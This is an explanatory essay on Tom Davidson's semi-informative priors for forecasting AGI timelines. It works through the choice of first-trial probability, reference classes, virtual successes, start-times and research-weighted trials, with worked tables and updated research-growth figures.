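A forecaster can derive the first-trial probability from a belief about a longer period. If they believe that AGI had a 25% chance within a century of effort, the formula gives a first-trial probability of 1/300. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Epoch AI's explainer called the method useless because a "first trial" of AGI isn't clear-cut and has no sensible probability. That would be a fair objection if forecasters had to estimate the odds directly for 1957, the first year of the count, but they don't.

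### Ambitious technologies that a field is trying to build

Davidson gives most weight to the class of ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious STEM field is explicitly trying to develop. In a supplementary essay, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, he argues that AGI belongs in this class. He cites the field's founding aim and about forty organisations that were working on AGI. One of them, DeepMind, spent $483 million on around 700 employees in 2018.

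He calls a technology feasible if a large proportion of experts think it will eventually be possible and a reasonable proportion think it may be possible within a number of decades. For AGI, the second condition relies on expert opinions about dates, which the prior is supposed to leave out.

The ideal evidence would be the rate at which STEM fields with ambitious goals succeed. Davidson did not have this rate, so he lists impressive achievements as an "intuition pump".

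| Development | From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Model of particle physics | 1895 | 1970 | 75 |
| Atom bomb | 1930 | 1945 | 15 |
| Periodic table | 1789 | 1871 | 82 |
| How DNA, RNA and proteins are related | 1927 | 1957 | 30 |
| Rapid sequencing and editing of DNA | 1927 | 2020 | 93 |
| Most of today's classes of antibiotics | 1900 | 1962 | 62 |
| From no powered flight to the moon landing | 1900 | 1969 | 69 |
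| From the first general-purpose digital computer to 3 billion internet users | 1945 | 2015 | 70 |
| From the first solar panel to 2.6% of the world's electricity | 1881 | 2017 | 136 |
| Electrification of the US and Britain | 1880 | 1960 | 80 |
| From the first commercial steam engine to 80% of US power | 1712 | 1860 | 148 |

The essay treats DNA as one example with two milestones. Counting the milestones separately gives 11 examples and reproduces Davidson's median of 75 years and mean of 78.

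He first uses the list to set a floor on the first-trial probability. He thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of AGI below 3% within 100 years of sustained effort, or below 1% within 30, because human brains show that general intelligence is possible and a lot can happen in a century. Either figure gives a floor of about 1/3000, though he says it should probably be 1/1000. Open Philanthropy's summary post, published alongside the report, assumes at least a 5% chance within the first 50 years, which is close to the 1/1000 floor. That makes AGI at least 1% likely by 2036 and at least 7% likely by 2100.

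For an optimistic estimate, Davidson uses the durations without adjusting them. If we expect AGI to take about as long as the listed items, the first-trial probability is between 1/100 and 1/50. Someone who thinks AGI resembles the quicker items could choose 1/50.

His conservative estimate is 1/300, and he gives several reasons for going lower. AGI may be a more ambitious goal than anything on the list, and it may need several distinct breakthroughs. If it takes the form of thousands of specialised programs, covering every human task could take more than a century. Researchers may also do better when they explore a new area freely than when they pursue a goal named in advance. An estimate of 1/300 implies a 25% chance within a century, which feels roughly right to him as a conservative view.

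### What a list of successes leaves out

The most important reason to set the first-trial probability lower is that Davidson chose the examples because they had succeeded. A project that failed, or that is still going after 200 years, has no completion date and so cannot appear in the table. The median of 75 years therefore describes only successful projects and is not an estimate of how long a new project will take.

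Davidson allows for this by dividing the conservative estimate by 3, a factor he doesn't derive. If every comparable effort succeeded on the same schedule as those on the list, half would succeed within 75 years, and the first-trial probability would be 1/76. At 1/300, only 20% succeed within 75 years, so that estimate amounts to assuming that about two in five comparable efforts succeed on that schedule.

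| Share of comparable efforts that succeed on the list's schedule | First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, after failure to 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1/76 | 10% |
| Two in five | 1/301 | 4.2% |
| One in five | 1/676 | 2.1% |
| One in ten | 1/1426 | 1.1% |

The forecast changes almost in proportion to the share, and the list contains no information about the share.

Davidson thinks the bias is smaller than it looks for two reasons. First, he counts a trial only when a serious field sustains its effort for a year, and researchers would probably abandon a hopeless aim, so a long run of trials is a sign of promise. Second, experts consider AGI feasible, which makes it more like the items that succeeded. The first argument is weak, because alchemists persisted for centuries, and it is much easier to say now than it was then that alchemy was not a serious field.

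The factor of 3 also doesn't correct for the fact that few of the items belong to the class. Physicists in 1895 were not trying to build the Standard Model, since they did not yet know of the electron or the nucleus, and nobody in 1712 was aiming for steam to supply 80% of American power. Most of the start dates mark a time when people lacked the relevant knowledge, so the durations may overstate how long anyone spent pursuing the goal. Four items (the internet, solar power, electrification and steam) measure how long a working technology took to spread, though leaving them out lowers the median only from 75 years to 69. Eight of the 11 items ended after 1956, so nobody at Dartmouth could have used them to set a prior.

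### Technologies that fields were seeking in 2020

Davidson checks whether a method that makes AGI look fairly likely would do the same for other ambitious projects, such as halting ageing or reading minds. He supposes that STEM fields were trying to build ten transformative technologies in 2020, and he expects fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive in a ten-year period. This caps the first-trial probability at 1/100. A more sceptical expectation of fewer than 0.25 lowers the cap to 1/300.

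If 0.5 successes are expected among ten technologies, each has an average 5% chance of success. The resulting ceiling on the first-trial probability depends on how long the fields have already been trying. Davidson's two ceilings fit projects that have failed for about 90 years. The same reasoning gives ceilings of 1/127 and 1/327 for AGI, which has 64 years of failure, and 1/191 and 1/391 for brand-new projects.

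Davidson considers this class highly relevant in principle, because nobody should trust a method that makes unrealistic predictions elsewhere. But he has very little confidence in the numbers. If there were 20 such technologies instead of ten, each would have half the chance, and the ceiling would fall from 1/100 to 1/300. The check also limits only the average across projects, so a forecaster can stay within it and still rate AGI well above average by rating the other projects lower.

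### Past developments that transformed work

Some people reject forecasts of AGI because its effects would be too large to be believable. Davidson quantifies this objection by asking how often technology has transformed work and society to a comparable degree. AGI is only one form such a transformation could take, so the yearly chance of AGI must be lower than the yearly chance that some transformation of this size occurs.

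He assumes that two transformations have happened (the spread of farming and the industrial revolution are the natural candidates) and that the chance of one in any year is proportional to the technological progress that year. This gives a ceiling of 1/130.

The weighting by progress greatly raises the ceiling. A rate of 1/130 corresponds to two events in all of history, if that history contains as much progress as 260 years at the present pace. If each of the roughly 10,000 years since farming spread counted equally, the ceiling would be 1/5000, and the chance of AGI by 2036 would be at most 0.3%. Some weighting is clearly right, because technology changes far faster now than it did in the Bronze Age, but the forecaster has to decide how much faster.

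Two events are also too few to estimate a rate precisely. If a process with a constant rate produced two events in 260 years, an 80% confidence interval for that rate would run from about 1/490 to 1/49 a year. Davidson acknowledges that there may be no past development with an impact comparable to AGI's, and rates the class as only somewhat informative.

### Mathematical conjectures

AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence relevant to AI forecasting, investigated how long notable mathematical conjectures stay open, without explicitly selecting them for difficulty. It found that an unsolved conjecture has about a 1/170 chance of being solved in the next year of research, and Davidson uses the same figure for AGI. At a constant 1/170 a year, mathematicians would solve half of all conjectures within about 118 years.

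Davidson considers the data on mathematical conjectures the best he has but also the least relevant. One advantage is that a conjecture goes on record before anyone knows how it will turn out, so the count can include failures. The sample may still be biased, because a conjecture that stays unproved for a century has more time to become notable.

The 1/170 figure describes conjectures that had already been open for various lengths of time, so it is not strictly a first-trial probability. In Davidson's model, a problem with an annual probability of 1/170 after 50 years of failure must have started at 1/120.

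The comparison with mathematical conjectures makes sense mainly as a measure of how often people make breakthroughs on hard intellectual problems, because proving a conjecture would not produce AGI, and AGI may not depend on any particular proof. Its relevance depends on whether AGI needs a similar breakthrough.

### From four classes to one range

The table shows the forecast that each estimate or limit would give by itself, with one virtual success and a start in 1956.

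| Reference class | First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, after failure to 2020 | 10% chance by, after failure to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious STEM goals, floor | above 1/3000 | above 0.5% | 2367 or earlier |
| Ambitious STEM goals, conservative | 1/300 | 4.2% | 2067 |
| Ambitious STEM goals, optimistic | 1/50 | 12% | 2040 |
| Technologies sought in 2020, conservative | below 1/100 | below 8.9% | 2045 or later |
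| Technologies sought in 2020, aggressive | below 1/300 | below 4.2% | 2067 or later |
| Past transformations of work | below 1/130 | below 7.7% | 2049 or later |
| Mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | 6.4% | 2053 |

Davidson did not find a precise formula useful for combining the reference classes. He favours a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, which gives a 1.5% to 8.9% chance of AGI by 2036. The top of the range matches the looser ceilings and excludes the optimistic 1/50, while the bottom matches the stricter version of the floor. Another reason to avoid values much above 1/100 is that the failures up to 2020 would then be strong evidence that AGI is impossible.

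He says he prefers the higher end of the range, but if he had to pick a number, he would pick about 1/300, "perhaps higher". The geometric midpoint of the range is 1/316, so 1/300 is only slightly above it.

Davidson calls all the arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by at least a factor of 3 in either direction. A factor of 3 around 1/300 covers 1/900 to 1/100, almost the whole range. The class descriptions also use vague words such as "ambitious" and "serious", so a slightly easier or harder definition of AGI would probably not change the estimates.

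Without a formula, readers who weigh the classes differently have to redo the last step by hand, and the result depends on how they average. Suppose a reader trusts only the record of STEM fields and gives equal weight to the conservative 1/300 and the optimistic 1/50. She could average the two probabilities, take their geometric mean, or average the denominators, 300 and 50.

| Method | First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, after failure to 2020 |
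|---|---|---|
| Average of the probabilities | 1/86 | 9.7% |
| Geometric mean | 1/122 | 8.0% |
| Average of 300 and 50 | 1/175 | 6.3% |

Averaging the probabilities gives more weight to the optimistic estimate, while averaging the denominators gives more weight to the conservative one. All three results are well above Davidson's 4%, so his choice of 1/300 is more conservative than an even split. Anyone who accepts the aggressive ceiling, however, would have to stay below 4.2%.

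### The reference class problem

AGI also fits classes that Davidson did not use. His reviewers suggested hard business problems, the number of years between a technology's inception and its realisation, and very hard ancient ambitions, for which their examples were immortality, teleportation, mind control, soothsaying, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the moon. Of those six, people have clearly achieved only the last. If people had pursued each for 2,000 years, one success in six would imply a first-trial probability of about 1/10,000 and a 0.16% chance of AGI by 2036.

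One reply is that Davidson counts a year as a trial only if a serious field makes a sustained effort. Nobody had a serious programme for reaching the moon until the twentieth century, so most of the 2,000 years don't count. But the forecaster must then decide whether AI research in 1956 was more like rocketry or alchemy, which is close to the original question of how hard AGI is.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The same event belongs to many classes with different success rates, and nothing about the event determines which class is right. In a 2007 paper, *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too*, Alan Hájek, who later reviewed Davidson's report with Jeremy Strasser, argued that versions of the problem arise both for theories that define probability as a frequency and for theories that treat it as a degree of belief, at least when the latter are substantive enough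 to guide anyone's reasoning.

Using several reference classes makes the forecast less dependent on any one of them, but the forecaster still has to choose the classes and their weights. Davidson credits Hájek and Strasser with the idea that if the plausible classes differ widely in difficulty, the forecaster should be less sure of the first-trial probability and use fewer virtual successes.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, raised a related objection in a 2021 essay, *Taboo "Outside View"*. He argued that "outside view" once meant forecasting from the frequency of similar events, but that people now apply the term to many other methods, including trend extrapolation, and that evidence for the original method does not automatically support the others. By that standard, the mathematical conjectures are the clearest reference class of the four because they provide many similar cases and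 a measured rate, while the class Davidson trusts most is closer to a list of analogies.

Where no class has both good data and close relevance, Davidson would rather make many weak arguments and see which values they support together. This works best if the arguments' errors are independent. But Davidson chose all four classes himself, already knowing that AGI had not arrived by 2020. If that knowledge lowered his range for the first-trial probability, the forecast counts the 64 years of failure twice, once in setting the probability and again in updating it.

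Estimates of AI risk face the same difficulty. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected reference classes for the risk of catastrophe from superhuman AGI but conceded that such AGI is "in a real sense unprecedented".

In his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020), the economist Robin Hanson wrote that an ideal mathematical paper makes its assumptions clear in the abstract and introduction, whereas in other papers the reader has to dig for them. Readers do have to dig for the arguments behind the first-trial probability, which are spread over four supplementary documents. In the main report, Davidson mentions that he adjusts for selection bias but not that he does so by a factor of 3.

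### Testing the method on past goals

The most direct way to check the method would be to apply it to past goals whose outcomes are now known. Davidson did not do this, and he wrote that much more work could go into finding and analysing data. His 11 achievements can't serve as the test because he included only successes. Six of them took 75 years or less, but that doesn't count against a first-trial probability of 1/300, which predicts that only 20% of all projects, including those that fail, would succeed in that time.

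A fair test would be to pick a past date, list the ambitious goals that serious fields had recently adopted, and count how many they reached within 50 years. With 20 such goals, a first-trial probability of 1/100 implies about seven successes, 1/300 about three, and 1/1000 about one. The list would have to come from documents of the time, because people are more likely to remember goals that were reached than goals that researchers quietly dropped.

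As few as 20 goals could be enough to distinguish between 1/100 and 1/1000, the two ends of Davidson's range, if the goals' outcomes are independent. If 1/100 were right, the chance of two or fewer successes would be only about 2%, and if 1/1000 were right, the chance of four or more would be about 1%. Distinguishing 1/300 from 1/1000 would take a longer list, since three successes would be unsurprising under 1/300 and only mildly surprising under 1/1000.

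## Choosing the start-time and the number of virtual successes

After choosing a first-trial probability, forecasters must decide how far the years without AGI should lower it. The start-time determines the number of failures, *n*, and the number of virtual successes, *v*, determines how much each failure counts. The chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(*N* + *n*/*v*), where 1/*N* is the first-trial probability, so both inputs affect only the term *n*/*v*.

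If *N* is large, that term makes little difference. The traveller's ten dry days lowered her estimate of the daily chance of rain from 1/2 to 1/12, or from 1/50 to 1/60, depending on where she started. If she counts each dry day double, by using half a virtual success instead of one, her two estimates become 1/22 and 1/70. The first is little more than half what it was, but the second has dropped by only a seventh. Epoch AI explains this pattern by correctly noting that even a proportionally large change to a small probability is small in absolute terms. In this example, the lower estimate also changed less in proportion.

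### How many virtual successes

The number of virtual successes expresses how sure the forecaster is of the first-trial probability. If that probability is 1/100 and there are ten virtual successes, 80% of the probability lies between yearly chances of about 1/160 and 1/70, so the forecaster claims to know quite precisely how hard AGI is. With one virtual success, the 80% range is much wider, from about 1/940 to 1/43.

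Davidson recommends choosing the number of virtual successes by asking how much a given run of failures should lower your estimate of the chance of success. The table starts from a yearly chance of 1/100.

| Virtual successes | Yearly chance after 50 failures | After 100 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/600 | 1/1100 |
| 0.5 | 1/200 | 1/300 |
| 1 | 1/150 | 1/200 |
| 2 | 1/125 | 1/150 |
| 10 | 1/105 | 1/110 |

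He finds the drop to 1/600 much too large. If the yearly chance is 1/100, fifty years of failure are more likely than not, so they shouldn't cut the estimate to a sixth. The estimate falls so far because, with 0.1 virtual successes, the initial 1/100 is an average of very different possibilities. About half the probability lies on yearly chances below one in 10,000. Only about 2% lies on chances above one in ten, but these contribute about two fifths of the average. Fifty years of failure make such high chances very unlikely, so the average drops sharply. This prior would suit someone who knew in advance that AGI must be either very easy or very hard, which the isolated person of 1956 does not know.

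He thinks the drop to 1/110 after a century is much too small. If the yearly chance were fixed at 1/100, a hundred straight failures would have a probability of about 37%, which is somewhat surprising and should lower the estimate further. A forecaster could reasonably update so little only if they had many close precedents for AGI.

Davidson finds the updates with one virtual success the most reasonable, followed by those with half a virtual success, and he would be surprised if many people preferred values far outside the range from 0.5 to 2. This appeals to intuition, and his other reasons are even weaker. He thinks the yearly chance is more likely to lie between zero and 1/10,000 than between 1/10,000 and 2/10,000, which argues against using more than one virtual success. He also finds exactly one convenient because it makes the median wait *N* − 1 trials, which could be a reason to choose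 it over an equally plausible value but isn't evidence about how hard AGI is.

The reference classes provide a better check. If the classes differ in difficulty, or the members within a class do, the prior should use fewer virtual successes, which makes it wider. When the first-trial probability is small, the middle 80% of the prior spans a factor of about 2.3 with ten virtual successes, 7 with two, 22 with one and 170 with half of one.

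Davidson's favoured range for the first-trial probability, 1/1000 to 1/100, spans a factor of ten. If this were a range for the yearly chance itself, it would correspond to about 1.5 virtual successes. But the first-trial probability is the average of the possible yearly chances, and the yearly chance must be more uncertain than its average, so the right number is probably lower. This supports using no more than about 1 virtual success, but it isn't enough to choose between 1 and 0.5.

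### Near dates hold while distant dates move

With a 1956 start-time and no AGI by 2020, Davidson's forecasts to 2036 are nearly the same whether he uses 1 or 0.5 virtual successes.

| First-trial probability | 0.1 virtual successes | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 2.0% | 4.1% | 6.4% | 8.9% | 11% | 14% |
| 1/300 | 1.6% | 2.7% | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.7% | 5.1% |
| 1/1000 | 0.93% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.6% |

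Raising the number of virtual successes increases the chance of AGI by 2036 only up to a limit. If the number were infinite, failures would not change the forecaster's estimate, and the chance would be 15%, 5.2% or 1.6% for the three first-trial probabilities. Lowering the number towards zero brings the chance towards zero too.

Even the gap between 8.9% and 6.4% overstates the disagreement, because the two forecasters probably wouldn't use the same first-trial probability. If they chose it to fit a belief about a longer period, such as an even chance of AGI within the first century, the forecaster using half a virtual success would need a higher value. Davidson suggests one near 1/50, which gives 8.0% by 2036. That is slightly too high for this example, since it implies a 56% chance within the century. A value of about 1/68 implies an even chance and gives 7.3% by 2036.

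The choice affects distant dates much more. The dates below are calculated with a first-trial probability of 1/300 and failures counted to the end of 2026.

| Virtual successes | 10% chance by | 25% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2212 | 3693 | more than 100,000 years from now |
| 0.5 | 2078 | 2197 | 2684 |
| 1 | 2067 | 2149 | 2395 |
| 2 | 2063 | 2130 | 2303 |
| 10 | 2059 | 2116 | 2246 |

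Going from one virtual success to half delays the 10% date by 11 years and the median by 289. The continuous form of the model shows why. The remaining wait until the chance of AGI reaches *q* is

(*vN* + *n*) × ((1 − *q*)^(−1/*v*) − 1)

Halving *v* from 1 reduces the first factor from 370 years to 220. For the median, the second factor rises from 1 to 3, so the wait grows from 370 years to 660. For the 10% date, the second factor rises only from 0.11 to 0.23, which slightly more than offsets the smaller first factor. The forecast for the next few decades depends mostly on today's yearly chance of success, which is 1/370 with one virtual success and 1/440 with half of one. A date centuries away also depends on how fast that chance would fall as failures continued.

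Adjusting the first-trial probability doesn't remove the difference. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/300 implies a 25% chance of AGI within a century. To keep that 25% with half a virtual success, a forecaster needs a first-trial probability of about 1/259. The 10% date is then 2073, only six years later than with one virtual success, but the median is still much later, at 2622.

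The same arithmetic changes the rule of thumb that a run of failures has an even chance of lasting about as long again. With half a virtual success and a negligible *N*, a run of *Y* years has an even chance of lasting another 3*Y* years. Davidson's conclusion gives 2*Y* years, but this doesn't follow from his formula, which puts the chance of no success in that time at the square root of 1/3, or 58%.

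### When failures start to count

Davidson defines the start-time as a date before which the lack of AGI is almost no evidence about the chance of success afterwards. The natural choice is 1956, when the field was founded. He also considers 1945, the date of the first digital computer; around 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols; and about 2000, when computing power comparable to a human brain's first became affordable. Someone might even argue for 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate parts of their work and AGI would automate all of it.

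The table uses one virtual success and treats every year since the start-time as a full trial.

| Start-time | Failures to 2020 | AGI by 2036 at 1/50 | AGI by 2036 at 1/300 | 10% chance by, at 1/300, after failure to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 20 | 19% | 4.8% | 2063 |
| 1956 | 64 | 12% | 4.2% | 2067 |
| 1945 | 75 | 11% | 4.1% | 2069 |
| 1650 | 370 | 3.7% | 2.3% | 2101 |
| 5000 BC | about 7,020 | 0.23% | 0.22% | 2840 |

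With a first-trial probability of 1/300, moving the start-time anywhere between 1945 and 2000 changes the forecast by less than one percentage point. Forecasters who think AI researchers had no chance of success in their first ten years could start in 1966, which gives 4.3%. Starting in 1650 changes the forecast noticeably. With a start-time of 5000 BC, the first-trial probability hardly matters, because seven thousand failed trials outweigh the initial belief.

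### Why ancient years should count for less

The apparently strong case for scepticism in the bottom row of the table depends on the assumption that every trial has the same chance of success. If each calendar year is a trial, this means a year in the Bronze Age was as likely to produce AGI as 2020 was. That is implausible because technology advances far faster now, so a year of failure in 3000 BC is much weaker evidence than a year of failure today.

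Davidson's remedy is to count an ancient year as a fraction of a trial. He tries three ways of setting the fraction:

- World population, on the idea that twice as many people should make twice as much technological progress.
- Growth in the world economy, as a percentage each year. This is a better indicator of technological progress than population, but harder to measure for ancient times.
- Technological progress in the leading countries, which he approximates by the percentage growth of French GDP per person. He chose France because it has usable data and was near the technological frontier in both Roman and modern times.

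Davidson scales each set of weights so that the average year from 1956 to 2020 counts as one trial. The nearly 7,000 years before 1956 then count as between 139 and 220 trials in total.

| Weighting | Trials from 5000 BC to 1956 | AGI by 2036 at 1/2 | At 1/100 | At 1/300 | At 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 168 | 6.4% | 4.6% | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| Economic growth | 220 | 5.3% | 4.0% | 2.7% | 1.2% |
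| Technological progress | 139 | 7.3% | 5.0% | 3.1% | 1.3% |
| Nothing before 1956 counts | 0 | 20% | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |

The more relevant measures have less certain data, and any estimate of French growth under the Romans is largely guesswork. Still, the three weightings roughly agree. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, they put the 10% date between 2083 and 2092, compared with 2067 for a 1956 start and 2840 for unweighted years.

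With one virtual success, the forecast depends only on the sum of *N* and *n*, so adding 139 early failures has the same effect as adding 139 to *N*. A first-trial probability of 1/300 in 5000 BC would have fallen by 1956 to 1/439 using technological progress, or to 1/520 using economic growth. Both figures lie within the range Davidson had accepted for a 1956 start. A forecaster can therefore either use the earlier start or keep the 1956 start and lower the first-trial probability a little, but shouldn't do both. Anyone who chose a low probability for 1956 because people had failed for millennia to mechanise thought has already counted those failures.

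The column for 1/2 shows Laplace's rule with a start-time of 5000 BC. The yearly chance would have fallen to between 1/141 and 1/222 by 1956, which is far more sensible than even odds. This range includes the 1/170 that AI Impacts found for mathematical conjectures, but the two calculations are unrelated.

### What the years of failure show

People often argue that AGI is very unlikely to arrive soon because they have been trying to build it for decades without success. We can use the model to test this argument by comparing the chance of AGI in a sixteen-year period before any failures with the chance after 64 failures.

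| First-trial probability | AGI within sixteen years, before any failures | AGI within sixteen years, after 64 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 94% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 25% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

The 64 failed years cut the forecast by nearly four fifths if the first-trial probability is 1/2, but hardly change it if that probability is 1/1000. A forecaster using Laplace's rule, which starts at 1/2, would need to have seen 1,583 failed years for the forecast to fall to 1%. With only 64, the first-trial probability has to be 1/1,521, which means believing in 1956 that AGI would probably take about 1,500 years. Adding the weighted ancient years makes little difference, since even the largest count, 220, still requires a first-trial probability of about 1/1,300.

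This result depends on not using too few virtual successes. With 0.1 virtual successes, Laplace's starting point of 1/2 and a 1956 start, the forecast is only 2.2% by 2036, and it is that low almost entirely because of past failure. A sceptic could therefore defend a very low forecast by defending the choice of 0.1. Within Davidson's preferred range, the lowest forecast from a starting point of 1/2 is 2.7%, which comes from half a virtual success and the largest count of ancient trials. He writes more loosely that past failure implies, at most, a chance below 5%. Either way, past failure can justify a low forecast, but to justify a negligible one the sceptic needs a separate reason to think AGI is extremely hard.

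Past failures lower the forecast substantially when the first-trial probability is high, and a late start-time removes most of those failures. Starting in 2000 instead of 1956 discards 44 of the 64 failures before 2021. This raises the chance by 2036 from 12% to 19% for a first-trial probability of 1/50, and from 8.9% to 12% for 1/100. For 1/1000 the chance stays at 1.5%, because the failures had barely lowered it. The highest forecasts therefore combine a high first-trial probability with a late start. For 1/100 with a 2000 start, using half a virtual success instead of one reduces the chance from 12% to 9.9%, which is still above the 8.9% given by one virtual success and a 1956 start.

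With one virtual success, discarding 44 failures makes the median 44 years earlier and the 10% date about five years earlier, whatever the first-trial probability. If that probability is 1/50, the median moves from 2145 to 2101, which shortens the remaining wait by more than a third. If it is 1/300, the median moves from 2395 to 2351, which shortens the wait by about an eighth.

Anyone who combines a late start-time with a high first-trial probability has to explain how AGI could be fairly easy and the failures before 2000 still not count. The obvious explanation is that researchers lacked a necessary ingredient, such as enough computing power. But then the count for projects in the reference classes, such as the atom bomb or the periodic table, should also begin only when their ingredients were available. Those projects would look quicker, so a late start may itself be a reason for a higher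 first-trial probability. Davidson did not redo his reference classes this way. Because he gives some weight to a first-trial probability of 1/100 with a late start, he raises the top of his range for AGI by 2036 from 9% to 10%. He also lowers the bottom from 1.5% to 1%, and his central estimate stays at about 4%.

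## Counting research effort and computation instead of years

Counting calendar years gives 1957 the same weight as 2020, although far more people worked on AI in 2020. Davidson cites a count of 22,400 researchers who published on AI in 2019 and assumes, for illustration, that there were ten in 1956. If research effort produces AGI, the field had many more chances of success in recent years than in early ones.

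Davidson therefore repeats the calculation, defining a trial first as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI, and then as a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to train an AI system. His central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 rises from 4% to 8% when he counts research and to 15% when he counts computation, mainly because he expected both to grow quickly.

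### Why a trial is a percentage increase

Using a single researcher-year as the unit, the obvious choice, leads to strange forecasts. With one virtual success, the chance of AGI rises from 25% to 75% while total research grows ninefold. In a field that grows by 11% a year, this takes 21 years, so half of the probability falls within about two decades. The first-trial probability only determines when that period begins. A forecaster who gave AGI a 25% chance within the first century of effort would have a 25% chance by 2056 and a 75% chance by about 2077. The isolated person of 1956 knows nothing that could justify singling out those two decades.

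The yearly chance also becomes implausible later on, because it levels off at about 10% and stays there for as long as the field keeps growing. After a thousand years of growing effort and no AGI, the forecaster would still give AGI about a 10% chance of arriving in the next year. Davidson rejects the absolute unit for both reasons.

If each trial is a fixed percentage increase in total research, every doubling has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, whether it goes from 100 researcher-years to 200 or from one million to two million. This suits someone who doesn't know even the order of magnitude of the effort AGI will take.

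Davidson also derives the percentage unit from a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let *A* be the level of AI technology, *L* the number of researchers at a given time, and δ a positive constant. The model's equation for the rate of progress is

d*A*/d*t* = δ*LA*^φ

The exponent φ measures how past progress affects present research. If it is positive, earlier discoveries make researchers more productive, and if it is negative, new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A*^φ and adding up over time turns *L* into *R*, the total researcher-years so far:

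*A*^(1 − φ)/(1 − φ) = δ*R*, so *A* is proportional to *R*^(1/(1 − φ))

Each 1% increase in *R* therefore raises *A* by a fixed percentage. If φ is 0.5, for example, the exponent is 2 and *A* rises by 2.01%.

The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that φ is less than 1. If φ were 1, technology would grow at a rate proportional to the number of researchers, but during the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially while the growth rate of technology stayed roughly constant. The second assumption is that every 1% increase in *A* has the same chance of producing AGI. Davidson concedes that this is not trivial, since one could instead assign the same chance to every equal absolute increase in *A*. Each successive 1% increase would then be more likely to produce AGI than the one before, and he sees no sign that impressive breakthroughs become more frequent in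 this way.

The absolute unit would follow from the same model if φ were exactly 1, because each researcher-year would then raise *A* by a fixed percentage. But this would no longer hold if φ differed even slightly from 1, and the evidence suggests that φ is below 1.

A percentage increase from zero is undefined, so the calculation must also assume that some relevant research took place before 1956. For total research to grow at a steady 11% from the start, that earlier research must have equalled nearly ten years of effort at the 1956 level. Early work in logic, statistics and computing could perhaps account for that much.

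### The researcher count

Davidson converts his yearly first-trial probability of 1/300 into one for the new trials, rather than estimating it from how many researcher-years other ambitious projects took. The 1/300 came from the records of other fields, whose research effort was also growing. Counting research should therefore give a different forecast from counting years only if AI research has grown unusually fast or slowly compared with those fields.

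For the typical rate he uses 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of American researchers from 1930 to 2014. For AI he uses about 11%, because the number of peer-reviewed AI papers had grown by 11.4% a year over two decades. One year of AI research then counts as

ln(1.11)/ln(1.043) = 2.48 ordinary years

The 64 years to 2020 become 159 ordinary years of failure, and the sixteen years to 2036 become 39.7 ordinary years of opportunity. The formula for yearly trials gives

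39.7/(300 + 158.6 + 39.7 − 1) = 8.0%

Davidson's own calculation gives 7.9%. The forecast doesn't rise by the full factor of 2.48, because faster growth means more past failures as well as more future opportunities. With one virtual success, a 1956 start and a constant growth rate, the chance by 2036 can't exceed the 20% that Laplace's rule gives, however fast the growth.

| First-trial probability, per calendar year | 3% growth | 7% | 11% | 16% | 21% |
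|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 7.3% | 11% | 13% | 15% | 16% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 6.0% | 7.9% | 9.7% | 11% |
| 1/1000 | 1.1% | 2.3% | 3.3% | 4.4% | 5.3% |

The columns cover the range of growth rates Davidson found in his sources, none of which directly measured the number of AI researchers over time. For example, attendance at the largest conferences had grown by 21% a year, while one set of publication data showed growth of only 3% a year over its last decade.

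The typical rate is just as uncertain and matters about as much. The 4.3% describes American research as a whole, in which a few large, slow-growing fields can hide many small, fast-growing ones. If the projects behind the 1/300 came from fast-growing fields, their success rate already includes the benefit of that growth. Raising the typical rate to 8.6%, the top of the range for individual fields in Davidson's source, lowers the central estimate from 7.9% to 5.1%. (His appendix table for this case carries the heading 4.3%, but its entries match 8.6%.)

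### The growth of AI research since 2020

More recent figures suggest slower growth. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, counts about 102,000 AI publications in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024, an average increase of 8.8% a year. Growth in 2024 was 6.3%.

The table shows the researcher-count calculation redone with a first-trial probability of 1/300 and failures counted through the end of 2026. It again assumes that no existing system meets Davidson's definition of AGI.

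| Growth of AI research | Ordinary years per calendar year | AGI by 2036 | 10% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% throughout (same as counting years) | 1.0 | 2.6% | 2067 |
| 6.3% throughout | 1.5 | 3.5% | 2057 |
| 8.8% throughout | 2.0 | 4.4% | 2051 |
| 11% throughout | 2.5 | 5.0% | 2048 |
| 11% to 2026, then yearly effort grows by 6.3% | 2.5, slowly falling | 4.3% | 2055 |

The last row is the most instructive because trials depend on how fast total research grows, rather than how fast yearly research grows. When growth in yearly research slows from 11% to 6.3%, the total keeps growing faster than 6.3% for decades, because each new year's research is still large compared with the total so far. A few slow years therefore change the forecast less than one might expect.

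Publications are also becoming a worse proxy for the relevant research. According to Stanford HAI, companies produced about 92% of notable AI models in 2025 but only about 11% of AI publications in 2024. They accounted for 17 of the 100 most-cited papers in 2021 and only six in 2024. If researchers at leading companies publish less of their work, research could be growing much faster than 8.8%. But assuming 11% growth instead of 8.8% moves the 10% date by only three years, so better data would not change the forecast much.

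### An exchange rate between research and computation

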